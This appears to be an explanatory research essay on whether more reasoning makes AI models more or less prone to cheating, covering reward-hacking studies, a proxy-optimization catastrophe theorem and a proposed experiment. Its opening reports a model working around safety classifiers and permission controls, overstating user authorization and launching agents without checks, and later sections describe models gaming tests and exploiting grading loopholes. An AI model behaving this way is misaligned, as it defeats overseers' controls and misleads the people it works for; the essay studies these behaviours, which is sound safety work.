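Evidence about invented justifications comes mostly from real incidents. After investigating cybersecurity incidents involving Claude, Anthropic reported two recurring problems. Claude tended to disregard or misinterpret evidence that it was on the real internet, and it was willing to take harmful actions to complete a task. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission controls, sometimes by overstating what the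 user had authorized. These cases, together with very rare cases of launching other agents without permission checks, made up less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 was trying to complete the user's task in these cases, not to pursue a goal of its own. Biased reasoning can therefore do harm even when the user wants the task done. But an incident alone can't show whether the model would have behaved better with less reasoning.

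### Ability, tendency and the number of actions

A model can cheat more often because it is more willing to cheat or because it finds more opportunities. For a single opportunity, the rate is

P(cheats) = P(finds the exploit) × P(uses it, once found)

Suppose that at low effort a model finds an exploit 20% of the time and uses it in half of those cases, so it cheats 10% of the time. At high effort it finds an exploit 60% of the time but uses it in only 30% of those cases, so it cheats 18% of the time. More reasoning has made the model less likely to use an exploit it finds, but it cheats nearly twice as often because it finds exploits three times as often.

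Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues reduced this problem by designing exploits that take little skill. In one setting, they even told the model in the prompt which wrong answer would score highest. So the small rise in exploitation with reasoning effort in their tests probably comes at least in part from a stronger tendency to exploit.

Greater ability is harder to rule out as an explanation in their comparison of models before and after reinforcement learning for reasoning. In four pairs of models, the model with this training gamed the tests 32–170% more often than the one without it. But some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the more complicated tasks to cheat.

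The third premise of the amplification argument, that exploits take longer to find, doesn't always hold. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* observes that models cheat when using a loophole is easier than solving the task. Its detection method cuts the reasoning short at different points and measures how early the model can get a high reward, because early success suggests a loophole.

Other loopholes take work to exploit. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes a model that would still use hints about its grading as the researchers made them harder to read, for example by writing them in an obscure programming language. More reasoning should help a model cheat mainly when the loophole is hidden.

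Higher effort can also lead an agent to take more actions. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) found that on one benchmark, a higher effort setting produced more reasoning within about the same number of turns. On the software benchmark SWE-bench Verified, it also increased the number of turns. More turns make cheating more likely even if the agent's tendency to cheat on each turn stays the same. With a 1% chance per turn, an agent will cheat at least once in about 10% of runs with 10 turns and 26% of runs with 30.

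Comparisons between models also suggest that the ability to cheat and the tendency to cheat can change separately. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that every model it analysed sometimes tried to cheat on cybersecurity tests, but more capable models did not clearly do so more often. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) concludes that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that the evidence on how often they cheat is mixed.

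### Optimizing over a very large set of outcomes

The experiments test models that search imperfectly, whereas *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) analyses an agent that understands its environment and always chooses the plan with the highest expected proxy reward. The proxy reward depends only on the outcome, not on how the agent reaches it.

They compare two extremes. A robot controlled by a random, untrained network will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximizes a random goal might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They set a threshold between these two levels of performance and call anything below it catastrophic.

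Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later made the reference points more concrete. The upper one is the value of what happens if nobody deploys the agent, and the lower one is the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Knocking over a vase lowers the value slightly below the upper point, while undoing most of what people have built would bring it close to the lower one.

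The main theorem gives the least information about the true reward that the proxy must contain to avoid catastrophe. In a simple version, each outcome is safe with a small probability ε, independently of the others. Each outcome is also attainable with probability p, and the designer does not know in advance which outcomes will be attainable. For the agent's choice to be safe with probability V, the proxy must contain at least this many bits:

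(1/p) × [V × log₂(V/ε) + (1 − V) × log₂((1 − V)/(1 − ε))]

The bracketed term is a KL divergence, measured in bits instead of nats. It is the information needed to raise from ε to V the chance that a single choice is safe. The factor 1/p appears because the proxy has to work for about 1/p different sets of attainable outcomes, each with its own highest-scoring outcome. Since the rewards are independent, information about one set doesn't help with another.

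If one outcome in a million is safe and the designer wants a 50% chance of safety, the part in brackets is about 9 bits. If each outcome has a one-in-a-billion chance of being attainable, the proxy needs at least 9 billion bits, or about 1.1 gigabytes. With less information, the agent's best plan is more likely than not to be unsafe.

Aouad and colleagues summarise the result as catastrophic performance with high probability. This summary fits the simple version, because every outcome there is either safe or unsafe. But the general theorem is about average reward, which could also fall below the threshold because of rare but very bad outcomes.

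Marklund and colleagues argue that the requirement is too demanding to meet in practice. They suggest that, for a coding agent, describing one outcome might take terabytes and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. But picking out a safe outcome can take far less information than describing it in full. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, however long its description is. The requirement reaches terabytes per outcome only if safe outcomes are astronomically rare, and nobody knows how rare they are.

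Assuming that rewards are independent makes the problem much harder, because an agent that learns one blackout is bad learns nothing about any other blackout. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which similar outcomes share a reward, but the rewards of different groups are still independent. Training gives a language model much broader knowledge of what people want, but that knowledge helps only if it affects the objective the agent pursues.

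The theorem also assumes that the designer finalizes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. Marklund and colleagues expect updating the proxy as the agent works would make the designer's task easier. And because the proxy scores only outcomes, it can't contain a rule against an action, such as "never edit the tests". The model therefore leaves out the main way reasoning is supposed to correct bad tendencies.

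A language model that reasons for longer may find better plans, but it doesn't search every possible plan. Developers usually stop training early and then fix the model's parameters, so the deployed model is not explicitly maximizing an objective. Marklund and colleagues leave open whether it might still behave as if it were maximizing one. Their result shows how dangerous very capable optimization of a flawed objective could be, but not that current models optimize this way.

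A second theorem shows that limited optimization can be useful. Under a mild condition, any nonzero amount of information is enough for some proxy, optimized to some strength, to do better than an uninformed plan. This resembles the early part of the best-of-n curve, where some selection on an imperfect score helps. But the theorem doesn't establish that the designer's proxy is suitable or how much optimization is safe. Best-of-n has its n-fold cap, whereas an agent that searches all plans has no such limit.

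### An experiment to separate the arguments

A decisive experiment would hold a model's ability and number of actions fixed while varying how long it reasons. Researchers could start with two copies of the same model, as Helff and colleagues did, and train one with a leaky check and the other with a sound one. They would then test both copies on tasks where cheating raises the score. The researchers would assign reasoning budgets at random, including a budget of zero, and record what the models did instead of asking what they would do.

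In half of the tasks, the prompt would describe the exploit. Finding it would take no skill, so any change in cheating would come from the model's willingness to use it. Cheating on these tasks should fall as the reasoning budget grows if the correction argument is right, and rise if the amplification argument is right. If cheating stays flat on these tasks but rises where the exploit is hidden, longer reasoning increases the model's ability to cheat but not its willingness.

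Cheating could also rise with the budget in the copy trained with the leaky check and fall in the other. Each argument would then hold for one of the copies, and training would determine which argument applies.

The researchers could also force a decision after each reasoning step, as Yuan and colleagues did. This would show how often a model drops an initial plan to cheat and how often it abandons an initial plan to be honest. If both happen equally often, the overall rate of cheating stays the same, and measuring only the final action would make it look as if reasoning had no effect.
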